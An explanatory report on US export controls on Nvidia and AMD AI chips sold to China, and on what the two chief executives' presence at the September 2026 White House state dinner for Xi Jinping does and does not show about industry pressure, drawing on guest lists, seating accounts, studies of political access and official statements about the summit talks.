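# The Nvidia and AMD chief executives at the White House state dinner for Xi Jinping, September 2026

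## The dispute over AI chip sales to China before the dinner

On 24 September 2026 President Donald Trump gave a state dinner at the White House for Xi Jinping, the president of China. The guests included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Lisa Su, the chief executive of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). Their companies design AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models, and both wanted to sell more of them in China. US export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers without government permission, restricted those sales. Whether the two executives' presence was evidence that the chip industry was pressuring Trump depends partly on the history of these rules, which the US government had changed about half a dozen times in four years.

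### What Nvidia and AMD sell

An AI model consists of billions of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly through a vast amount of simple arithmetic, and running the model takes more arithmetic for every answer. The main processor in an ordinary computer does a few of these calculations at a time, while AI chips, which descend from the graphics processors (GPUs) in gaming computers, do thousands at once. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres. A developer with fewer or weaker chips can still build a model, but the work takes longer or the model is smaller.

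A chip's usefulness for this work depends on how fast it calculates, fetches data from memory and exchanges data with neighbouring chips. US officials have set limits on each of these at one time or another, and much of the history below concerns which one they chose to measure.

Nvidia is by far the larger company. It reported revenue of $44.1 billion for the three months to April 2025, including $39.1 billion from its data centre business (Nvidia, 2025). AMD reported total revenue of $7.7 billion for the following quarter (AMD, 2025). Neither company runs its own chip factories. Contract manufacturers, chiefly in Taiwan, make the chips, which later allowed Washington to collect money on them as imports.

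Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it since. In December 2025, Trump decided to let the company sell one of its better chips in China. In *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*, the Associated Press reporter Boak (2025) wrote that the decision reflected Huang's growing power and close relationship with the president. Su, an electrical engineer, has led AMD since 2014.

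### From a limit to a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls. Its main measure for AI chips is "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. BIS puts chips above a set threshold on its list of controlled goods. Companies can ship those chips to China only with an export licence, which permits them to send a controlled product to a named buyer.

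The company then applies, giving the chip's specifications and the buyer's identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other government departments that review the application follow a published policy, which often largely decides the outcome in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", the reviewers start from a refusal that the applicant has to overcome. Under "case-by-case" review, they start from no fixed answer. In January 2026, BIS moved one group of chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In that rule, BIS estimated that the change would bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

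The government then refuses the licence, grants it, or grants it with conditions, which may cover inspection before shipment or who can use the chips. In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia (2026) warned investors that licences might be temporary or carry terms that it or its customers could not or would not meet.

Even if the United States licenses a sale, the Chinese government can also tell its own companies not to buy. By the time of the dinner, it had been restricting purchases for months.

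### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The US government first restricted Nvidia's sales in August 2022, when it imposed licence requirements that covered the A100 and the H100, then the company's leading AI chips. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a general rule in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rule covered chips, supercomputers and the machinery for making advanced semiconductors. Its chip provisions took effect on 21 October.

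Nvidia answered with the A800 and the H800, versions of the same chips with slower links to other chips. The 2022 rule tested both processing performance and link speed, so it did not cover a fast chip if its links were slow enough. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, which BIS published on 17 October 2023, dropped the link speed test and added one for "performance density", which is processing performance relative to the area of the chip. BIS described the new threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds", and Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said it would cover the A800 and H800. The 2023 rules also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery, to prevent Chinese firms from avoiding the controls by ordering through foreign subsidiaries.

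Both American companies redesigned their chips to fit within the 2023 limits. Nvidia produced the H20, an AI chip with reduced performance for the Chinese market, and AMD produced the MI308. The H20 calculated much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but kept fast memory, which is an advantage in running a trained model.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Officials had again changed the measure they used to restrict chips, and the requirement now covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. They said they were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the Bangkok Post's *Nvidia expects $5.5 bn hit as US targets chips sent to China*. Nvidia first estimated the cost at $5.5 billion but eventually booked a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase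 commitments. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue.

The new requirement also applied to AMD's MI308. In its *Form 8-K* (2025), AMD told investors that its charges could reach $800 million and that there was "no assurance that licenses will be granted". The eventual charge was about that much. The April decision gave Nvidia an expensive quarter, but it turned what would have been an operating profit for AMD into a loss of $134 million.

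The reversal came in July, when Nvidia announced in a post that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". The April requirement still applied, so Nvidia needed a licence, but it now expected to get one. Some members of Congress immediately objected and called on Trump to reconsider, S&P Global reported.

### The government takes a share

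In August 2025 the White House announced a deal under which Nvidia and AMD could sell their chips in China while the US government took 15% of the sales. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) called the arrangement unusual. Export licences normally depend on the buyer and what the goods can do, but this deal added a share of revenue. Nvidia told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15% or more but had never published a regulation requiring it.

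In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia (2026) put its H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million. Fifteen per cent of that is $9 million, a trivial amount for either party. The arrangement mattered more as a precedent, because it showed that the administration was willing to sell access to the Chinese market.

Four months later, on 8 December 2025, Trump went further. He wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", as quoted in TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025). He added that he had told Xi about the decision and that Xi had responded positively. The Commerce Department was working out the details for AMD and other chipmakers. The permission did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or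 the coming Rubin generation.

This changed the principle of the policy as well as the percentage. Nvidia and AMD had built the A800, H800, H20 and MI308 to fall within American export limits. The H200 is an ordinary Nvidia product, sold in the United States and considerably more powerful than the H20. Huang had argued for such a change five days earlier, the day he met Trump and then Republican senators. He told reporters that China would not accept degraded chips, so American firms should offer the most competitive ones they could.

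### How the H200 decision became a rule

The policy announced on social media took legal effect on 15 January 2026, two days after BIS issued its rule. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. To qualify, a company has to certify that it meets many conditions.

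Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that no US customer will wait longer because of the Chinese order, and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for the United States. For each chip model, the total computing power that goes to China may not exceed half of what has gone to US customers since the model went on sale, so the limit rises as Americans buy more.

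The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any of those customers who are in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries and will rent the chips over the internet. The chips cannot be sold for military use. Before any shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test the chips there to confirm that they perform as the application describes, though it may test only a sample of each batch.

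That last condition also made it possible to collect the 25%. The milder policy applies only to exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 bound for China has to enter the United States first. On 14 January Trump signed a White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, that put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips from the following day. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), names the H200 and the MI325X as examples.

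The body of the proclamation does not mention China, but the exemptions make the target fairly clear. They cover chips for data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, consumer products and public agencies in the United States. The tariff therefore falls on chips that are not intended for American use, as White & Case put it in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). The proclamation also rules out the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this tariff is formally a tax on imports. It also has a published legal text, which the 15% share never had.

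By the eve of the dinner, the US government had agreed to allow limited sales of H200s to China, and Nvidia had begun shipping them. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed because the Chinese government was restricting sales. Huang and Su needed the consent of both governments, whose heads would be at the dinner.

### The arguments on each side

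In its security case, set out in 2022 and 2023, BIS said that advanced chips help China's armed forces plan and decide faster and more accurately, jam and intercept signals, and develop new weapons, and help the Chinese state monitor its citizens. Beijing's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which uses civilian technology for military ends, adds to the concern because chips bought by civilian companies may end up serving the army.

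Huang has argued for years on commercial grounds that the controls have shut American firms out of the Chinese market and encouraged Chinese alternatives without slowing Chinese AI (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia adds that its absence from China helps competitors win customers and software developers there, a base they can then use to challenge it elsewhere.

Government and industry no longer hold clearly opposing positions. When BIS announced the H200 rule in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the rule by saying that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Nvidia's own argument. Opposition was firmer in Congress, where Brown found broad support for controls on AI exports. By the time of the September 2026 dinner, Trump had already granted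 a large part of what the industry wanted.

### What a seat at a state dinner can show

A state dinner, a formal banquet for a visiting leader, is among the highest diplomatic honours an American president can give, and presidents usually reserve it for the leaders of allied countries, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia CEO to attend Trump dinner for Xi, source says* (2026). As of mid-September, Trump had held only one in his second term, for King Charles and Queen Camilla of Britain. Xi had hosted a state dinner for Trump in China in May 2026, which Huang also attended, along with Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tim Cook, formerly of Apple.

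The president and the first lady host state dinners in Washington, and the White House issues the invitations in their names. A company may seek a place, but an executive attends only if the White House extends an invitation and the executive accepts. The decision to invite may have little to do with what the executive wants. A president might want the head of Nvidia in the room to impress a visitor, because he likes him, or because any list of leading American business people would look odd without him.

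This makes attendance hard to interpret. An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the larger the difference, the stronger the support. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the chip companies were using the dinner to press for sales. If Huang was 90% likely to attend with such a campaign and 80% likely to attend without one, his attendance should raise that estimate to only about 53%. If he was only 30% likely to attend without one, it should raise the estimate to 75%.

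The figures are invented, but they illustrate that the chief executives' attendance is evidence of industry pressure only to the extent that it would have been less likely without that pressure. They may have been just as likely to attend if there had been none.

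## The guest list and the seating plan

Most of the other people on the guest list had nothing to do with chips, which helps in judging how likely the White House was to invite Huang and Su anyway.

### How the names came out

Huang's name came first, on 15 September, nine days before the dinner, when a source told Reuters that he would attend. AsiaOne reported that the White House press team did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. On 17 September, Revell's Fox Business article *Tech power players land seat at table for high-stakes dinner* (2026) named him alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple. An anonymous US official then gave Agence France-Presse a longer list that included Huang, and described the dinner as a sought-after ticket, according to *白宮設國宴迎習近平 輝達、OpenAI執行長將出席* (2026) from Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社).

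Su's name took longer to appear. Altus (2026) reported in *Tech giant CEO announces she will attend Trump-Xi state dinner* that Su confirmed her attendance on 23 September, the day before the dinner. On the day itself, a Trump administration official gave the New York Times the names of some guests, again including Huang but not Su. The newspaper learned about Su from a former official and other people who knew about the invitations, according to its article republished in The Straits Times as *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026). Officials seem to have been keener to publicise Huang's attendance, though that may only be because he is better known.

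The White House released its full guest list that evening. The Associated Press version, published by ABC News as *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026), includes Huang with his wife, Lori Huang, and Su with her husband, Daniel Lin. Photographs show that both executives attended, and *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass* (Weissert, 2026) notes that Huang wore a tuxedo instead of his usual black leather jacket.

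### The leaders' table

Huang and Su sat with Trump and Xi. *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper *The News International*, lists the seats anticlockwise from Trump: Melania Trump, Elon Musk, Su, Lin, Jensen Huang, Lori Huang, Cook, Xi's wife Peng Liyuan, and Xi. Vice President JD Vance and his wife sat elsewhere.

Other outlets confirm who sat at the table, though not every seat. *川普國宴請習近平！科技大咖誰坐主桌？* (林, 2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, used images released by the White House to identify the same four executives and two spouses. *白宫国宴主桌都有谁？* (万 and 曾, 2026), from a news account run by Shenzhen's state television station, lists the same names. Associated Press photographs also show Huang and Musk there, according to *習特會︱白宮國宴衣香鬢影 黃仁勳及馬斯克獲安排坐主家席︱多圖* (星島頭條, 2026), from the Hong Kong newspaper group Sing Tao. A later 星島頭條 article put Su next to Musk, which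 fits the order above.

If the table was round and those ten people filled it, Huang sat directly opposite Trump. Neither he nor Su sat beside either president. Musk and the first lady were between Su and Trump, while Lori Huang, Cook and Peng were between Huang and Xi. Huang and Su were close enough to talk with the presidents across the table, but not privately.

The subheading of the article in The News International goes further, saying that AI safety and the chip trade "dominated the table talk". Nothing in the article supports this. It reports nothing that anyone at the table said, and the only conversation it mentions is between Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who were not sitting there. Weissert's longer account covers the toasts, the clothes, the menu and Trump's offer to show his guests the building site of his new ballroom after the entertainment, but doesn't mention any discussion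 of chips at dinner. Huang and Su may well have raised the subject at dinner or afterwards, but the subheading isn't evidence that they did.

Language may be one reason these four executives sat at Xi's table. 林 pointed out that Huang and Su both have a Chinese-language background, which is useful there. Another possible reason is that all four companies sell physical products in China, whereas China blocks the main services of Meta, Google and OpenAI. Size may also have played a part. *黃仁勳含金量炸！川習會國宴主桌名單掀內幕 科技4天王市值破380兆* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, put the four companies' combined market value at more than $12 trillion. But size cannot explain Su's seat, because AMD is a much smaller business than Microsoft or Amazon, whose leaders sat elsewhere.

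### Counting the business guests

Salina Post's *Trump's state dinner for Xi menu and list of who was invited* (2026) reprints the complete list, which includes business leaders, cabinet members, Chinese officials, Supreme Court justices, Fox News hosts and Trump's relatives. Not counting spouses and children who came as companions, 35 guests lead companies or hold senior posts in them. Some could go in more than one row below. Musk, for instance, runs a rocket company and a car company and has interests in AI.

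| Industry | Guests | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4 | Huang (Nvidia), Su (AMD), Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm) |
| Other technology | 10 | Cook (Apple), Zuckerberg (Meta), Altman and Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin (Google), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Jeff Bezos (Amazon), Michael Dell (Dell), Eric Yuan (Zoom) |
| Finance and payments | 11 | The heads of BlackRock, Blackstone, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Altimeter, Visa, Mastercard and the New York Stock Exchange, a second Goldman executive, and a co-founder of Susquehanna |
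| Aerospace, defence and cars | 5 | Musk (SpaceX and Tesla) and the heads of Boeing, Lockheed Martin, GE Aerospace and General Motors |
| Everything else | 5 | The heads of ExxonMobil, Pfizer, LVMH and Paramount Skydance, and the controlling shareholder of Las Vegas Sands |

Chip companies account for four of the 35, or 11%, and finance for nearly three times as many. The four chip companies have different interests. Micron makes memory chips and Qualcomm is best known for phone processors, so only Huang and Su lead companies at the centre of the dispute over AI chips.

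Intel and Broadcom are missing from the guest list, as are Applied Materials and Lam Research, which make machinery for chip factories. Since 2022, export controls have limited what those two equipment makers can sell in China, so a dinner about semiconductor trade would probably have included at least one of them. The guest list looks more like a list of large American businesses, with extra technology companies and a few of the president's friends and donors.

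The organisers gave chip companies more prominence at the leaders' table than on the guest list, as two of the four executives at the table run chip companies. A random draw of four from the 35 names would include two or more chip executives about one time in 18. The seating was not random, however, and the language and business reasons above could explain it.

The list also included officials the two executives could have spoken to elsewhere in the room. The Americans included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS. The Chinese officials included Vice Premier He Lifeng, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao and Zheng Shanjie, who chairs the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The Chinese officials were arguably more useful for Huang to meet, because Nvidia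 had licences for more chips than the Chinese government was letting its companies buy.

### Who was not there

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, did not attend. Several reports noted his absence, and 三立新聞網's *白宮國宴登場！川普款待習近平 黃仁勳蘇姿丰坐主桌「這家AI大咖缺席」* (2026) mentioned it in the headline. The News International described Amodei as someone who has called for stricter safety rules. He has also long been the best-known business leader opposed to selling powerful chips to China. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that the United States should keep such chips out of China and enforce its rules better.

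Two sellers of AI chips had dinner with the presidents, while Amodei, the most prominent corporate opponent of selling them to China, was absent. This contrast may mean less than it seems to. The reports do not establish whether the White House left Amodei out or he declined. The list also includes other AI developers, such as OpenAI and Google, that are Nvidia's customers and compete with Chinese companies, so they too have reasons to want the best chips to stay in the United States.

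The White House guest list had no Chinese company executives on it either. A delegation of Chinese chief executives was reportedly being prepared a week before the summit, but Xi arrived without one, according to CNA's *Who's coming to dinner?* (2026). The New York Times reported that several executives of Chinese companies traveled to Washington separately, and that it was unclear whether they had been invited to the dinner.

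Huang and Su's potential customers in China are companies that build data centres and train models. The heads of those companies did not attend. If they had, the dinner could have served as an informal sales meeting. The only Chinese guests were officials and their staff, who could allow purchases but would not place the orders.

### The technology dinner and the Beijing trip

Trump had gathered business leaders on two comparable occasions in the previous year or so. Su attended one and Huang the other.

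The first was a dinner for technology leaders at the White House on 4 September 2025. Smith (2025) listed the guests for Fortune in *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump’s high-profile tech dinner*. Su attended and praised the administration's support for the semiconductor industry. Mehrotra of Micron and the president of Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips, also attended. Smith noted that Huang, who was absent, tended to skip high-profile events and preferred one-to-one meetings.

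Three months after that dinner, and shortly after meeting Huang in person, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. The rule that followed in January also covered AMD's MI325X, so the executive who attended the dinner and the one who missed it got the same terms. This is only one small test of how much such dinners matter, and Su may have had private meetings too, but Huang's presence at that dinner was not what won over the White House.

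The second occasion was Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, for which Huang was not on the original list. People familiar with the conversations told Semafor that he and Trump had discussed how his presence might attract unwanted scrutiny. One source said that staying at home would avoid "awkward conversations" about selling chips to China. Trump's decision on the H200 had already angered Republicans who favour a harder line on Beijing. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had mocked Huang on television for wanting Americans to trust the Chinese Communist Party.

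The White House then invited the heads of Micron and Qualcomm. This suggests that officials were worried about Nvidia in particular, whose sales had caused a quarrel within the party, rather than trying to avoid the subject of chips altogether.

On the morning of 12 May, after seeing news reports that Huang was not coming, Trump phoned him and asked him to join the trip. Huang flew to Alaska and boarded Air Force One during its stop there. Nvidia's spokesperson said he was going at Trump's invitation "to support America and the administration's goals". Huang had told CNBC the week before that it would be a privilege to go.

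By then, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had told Bloomberg that leaving Huang out signalled that American chip companies did not have much to discuss with the Chinese government. That was a reasonable interpretation of the list at the time. But the list then changed because the president had been reading the news, and there was no sign that chip policy had changed too. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the September list.

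The Beijing trip also gives a rough idea of how likely Huang was to be at the September dinner anyway. *Who was on Trump's plane to China?* (Chapman, 2026) lists 17 of the executives who went. Su was not among them. Huang, Mehrotra and Amon ran chip companies. The other 14 came from businesses such as Boeing, Cargill, Visa and Citigroup, and ten of those 14 were also on the September guest list.

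That is 71%, which suggests that an executive who had been to Beijing with Trump had a good chance of a place at the return dinner even if their company didn't sell chips. The earlier example started from a 50% chance that the companies were using the dinner to press for sales, and it used an invented figure for how likely Huang was to attend if they were not. Replacing that figure with 71%, and still assuming he was 90% likely to attend if they were, his attendance raises the estimate from 50% to about 56%. The sample is tiny, and one of the 14 is Coherent, which makes lasers and optical components and could arguably count as a chip company. Counting it as one would raise the 71% to 77% and make Huang's attendance even weaker evidence that the companies were pressing for sales.

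Su's invitation is harder to explain because she had not been to Beijing. But she had attended the September 2025 technology dinner, and nine of its business guests were on the list a year later, including the heads of Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of those no longer on the list were investors or people from smaller companies. AMD was by then worth more than $1 trillion, so its chief executive was unlikely to be among the first dropped, and her invitation is less surprising than her seat at the leaders' table.

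### What research finds access is worth

Still, the best-known studies of access to a president suggest that companies gain from it.

In *All the President's Friends* (2020), the finance economists Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang matched names in the Obama White House's published visitor logs for 2009 to 2015 with executives of large listed companies and found nearly 2,300 meetings. Between ten days before a meeting and forty days after it, the companies' shares gained an average of a little under 0.9% beyond what movements in the wider market explain. Companies with access also seemed to do better at winning government contracts and regulatory relief.

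Executives may visit the White House when their companies are already doing well. The two economists partly addressed this possibility by looking at the 2016 election, which most investors expected Hillary Clinton to win. Trump's victory suddenly made connections to the Obama administration less useful. In the next three days, shares in companies with those connections did about 0.8 percentage points worse than shares in similar companies without them.

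For a company worth $1 trillion, a gain of 0.9% is $9 billion. But the 0.9% is an average over thousands of visits, so it doesn't show what a single dinner was worth. AMD's shares can move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason. Investors also knew beforehand that both executives were going, since the news about Huang had come out more than a week earlier and the news about Su the day before. The dinner fell on the same day as talks between Trump and Xi, which could have moved chip shares by themselves. And a rise in a share price doesn't show whether an executive asked for anything, or what it was.

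For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. All the members who would attend had given money to campaigns. The organisation told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were local donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff was available 12.5% of the time when the office was told the visitors were donors, compared with 2.4% when it was not.

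Because the organisation chose the offices at random, the difference is hard to explain by anything except the mention of donations. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that donations help people get meetings than a comparison of donors with everyone else. But Kalla and Broockman did not measure whether the meetings changed anyone's vote, and a junior official deciding whether to pass on a request from strangers has little in common with a president choosing his dinner companions. Huang did not need help to get a meeting. He had travelled with Trump to the Middle East, Britain and China, and Trump had phoned him personally about the China trip.

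That makes the dinner less valuable to Huang than it would be to most people. The visitor logs and the experiment both compare having access with not having it, and Huang already had plenty, so an evening in a crowded East Room would have added little. It may have been worth more to Su, who had not been on the Beijing trip and whose company gets less of the president's attention. If the invitation offered either of them anything unusual, it was a seat at the same table as Xi.

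### The host's choice and the guest's

Trump's White House drew up the guest list, so it is mainly evidence about Trump. He had been working hard to impress Xi and had even met him at the airport, which presidents do not normally do. A table with the heads of Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla fits that effort. It could also have reminded Xi of what the United States has that China wants. 三立新聞網 reported that analysts saw the seating as a sign that Washington considers AI and semiconductors important leverage in its dealings with Beijing. On that reading, Trump was using the two chip executives to send Xi a message, which is almost the opposite of the executives putting pressure on Trump.

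Trump had used business guests in a similar way at the technology dinner a year earlier. He asked Zuckerberg in front of the other guests how much Meta planned to invest in the United States, and Zuckerberg said $600 billion. Executives may come to these events wanting something from Trump, who also wants something from them and sets the terms.

The invitation reveals much less about Huang and Su. They accepted it, as nearly anyone running a large American company would have. Refusing would have meant turning down Trump, who decides whether they can sell chips in China, at a dinner for Xi, who decides whether Chinese companies can buy them. Executives in their position would have gone whether or not they planned to discuss chips. In May, Huang was apparently prepared to stay at home because his presence might make trouble for Trump, and he went when Trump asked him to. That suggests he takes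 care to stay on good terms with the president, which is useful for lobbying but is not itself lobbying.

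## Official accounts of the talks and whether chip controls came up

If Nvidia and AMD were pressing for sales, the subject could naturally have come up in the talks between Trump and Xi on the day of the dinner. No official seems to have said that the two leaders would avoid discussing chip controls in September, or that they had avoided it, although coverage before the summit gave the impression that export controls would be off the agenda. The closest statement came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick three weeks before the dinner, in answer to a narrower question.

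### Lutnick's answer on 2 September

Lutnick took questions in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, after a meeting of G20 ministers on innovation. When a reporter asked whether Trump and Xi might consider easing technology export controls, he replied "I don't think so", according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). He said Trump had already offered China the H200 and equivalent chips from AMD, which he called an "olive branch". He added that "the Chinese haven't really taken it up", so "we're just gonna let it go".

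This prediction was only about easing the controls, and the leaders might have discussed them in other ways. Xi could have complained about the rules, or Trump could have asked why Chinese companies were not buying the chips he had already approved. American officials could have raised remote access, in which customers in China use AI chips in other countries over the internet. Lutnick discussed that problem at the same press conference, describing a data centre leased to one company, which passes access through several others until it reaches an adversary. He compared enforcement to "whack-a-mole".

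A South Korean report made Lutnick's answer sound broader. The headline of *Lutnick* (Lee, 2026), a Financial News article, called export controls "unlikely" to be on the summit agenda, omitting the word "easing". The article credits the remarks to a CNBC interview and quotes Lutnick as replying "It will not be" to the question about easing. The other quotations match the Chapel Hill ones almost sentence for sentence, so this is probably the same hedged reply, made firmer by translation into Korean and back.

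Lutnick's Commerce Department writes the export controls, so he would probably have known if it was preparing to relax them. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were handling the talks with China, and Trump had announced the H200 decision himself on social media. Lutnick's expectations on 2 September are therefore weak evidence about what Trump said to Xi on the 24th.

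### What Greer said in May

Greer gave a much firmer denial in May, but it was about Trump's visit to Beijing that month. He told Bloomberg TV that the two sides had not talked about chip export controls at their meeting, Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters. Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026) is timestamped 12:13 a.m. UTC on 15 May, which was morning in Beijing but still the evening of 14 May in Washington. That is presumably why some accounts date the interview to the 14th.

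Greer had just said that chip controls were "not a major topic", so they could have been a minor one. Both sentences were about the bilateral meeting, not anything the leaders said to each other at meals or on tours.

Trump gave conflicting accounts of whether he and Xi discussed chips. He first said that the chip issue "didn't come up" and that China had not approved H200 purchases "because they chose not to", according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. But The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) quotes him as saying that he did discuss Nvidia's chips with Xi.

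These statements may conflict less than they seem to. Washington already allowed H200 sales, so Trump and Xi could have discussed whether China would buy the chips without discussing the American rules. Greer said in the same interview that approval of H200 purchases was up to China. But anyone relying on his denial alone would have concluded that Nvidia's chips played no part in the leaders' conversations, whereas Trump said they did.

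Officials may also have changed chip policy during that visit, even though the subject supposedly did not come up in the meeting. Reuters reported that Washington cleared H200 sales to several large Chinese technology companies shortly after Trump met Xi, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*.

Greer's denial was about an earlier summit, but it could easily be mistaken for a comment on the September one. Stan (2026) repeated it, correctly dated, in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, an article about who would attend the September dinner, published five days beforehand. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) could also be mistaken for an account of the September talks, but it was published on 15 May. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments",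 as reported by Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. That remark was about AI agreements and doesn't show whether the leaders discussed chips.

### The American and Chinese accounts of September

Vice Premier He Lifeng led a Chinese delegation to Washington from 19 to 23 September to prepare for the summit. China's commerce ministry said the two sides would discuss economic and trade issues "of mutual concern", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US and China Negotiators Rush to Finalize Talks Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), which may or may not have included chips. After he and Greer met the delegation on the 20th, Bessent said they had discussed trade and AI, including a formal dialogue on AI and how to start up the Board of Trade, which the two governments had agreed to create in May. Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026)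 reported no mention of chip controls by Bessent.

After a summit, each government usually publishes a readout, a summary of the talks. China's official news agency, Xinhua, published an account of Xi's remarks on the day of the summit. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the White House had no immediate readout of the exchange on Taiwan. The White House later published a fact sheet, and on Saturday 26 September both governments announced what they had agreed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) covered the leaders' public remarks at the White House before the talks.

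| Subject | American officials | Chinese officials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Bessent: both sides will extend the truce by two months | Commerce ministry, before the summit: issues "of mutual concern" | *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*; Deccan Chronicle |
| AI | Trump: leave it "exactly where it is" | Xi: keep it "under human control" | The Business Times |
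| Taiwan | No immediate White House readout | Xi: the US should handle it "with prudence" | *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* |
| Military contacts | Faster work on crisis communications | The same, and Xi called for regular military dialogue | CBS News; *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* |
| Technology | Trump: it would be a subject of the talks, along with security and AI | Longstanding criticism of US chip controls | The Business Times |

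In the remarks these outlets quoted from the visit, Trump, Xi, Bessent and Greer did not mention chip controls. The closest reference was Trump's use of the word "technology", which is too broad to show whether he meant them.

The accounts also differ on subjects that the leaders certainly addressed. Trump insisted that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, on the same day that Xi called for the two countries to manage its development. Governments also use fact sheets to publicise results, so if Xi had complained about chip controls and Trump had changed the subject, the White House would have had little reason to mention it.

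Reporters had few chances to ask questions. Mills noted that the summit ended without a formal press conference. When the White House brought journalists in to see Trump and Xi together, the two leaders were touring the presidential helicopter and the new helipad on the South Lawn. Trump brushed aside policy questions and told the journalists that Xi "loves good granite".

### The truce, the AI dialogue and what was left for later

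The main economic result was an extension of the trade truce that ended the 2025 tariff fight. The truce was due to expire in November, and Bessent said the two sides had agreed to add two months. He complained that China was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, though it was on course to buy the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised. US officials said deliveries of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, were also falling short.

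The truce is partly an agreement about export controls. The deal that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 suspended a set of Chinese controls on rare earths and a US measure called the Affiliates Rule, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). That rule extends US restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. Negotiating an extension of the truce therefore meant negotiating over at least one US export control, so the claim that export controls were off the agenda in September could be true only of the controls on AI chips.

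*Five key takeaways* reported that the extension appeared to push tariffs, Chinese purchases, rare earths and "technology restrictions" into the next round of talks. This is the reporters' interpretation, and the article quotes no official promising to negotiate over AI chips. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) likewise listed technology competition among the difficult questions that the summit left unresolved.

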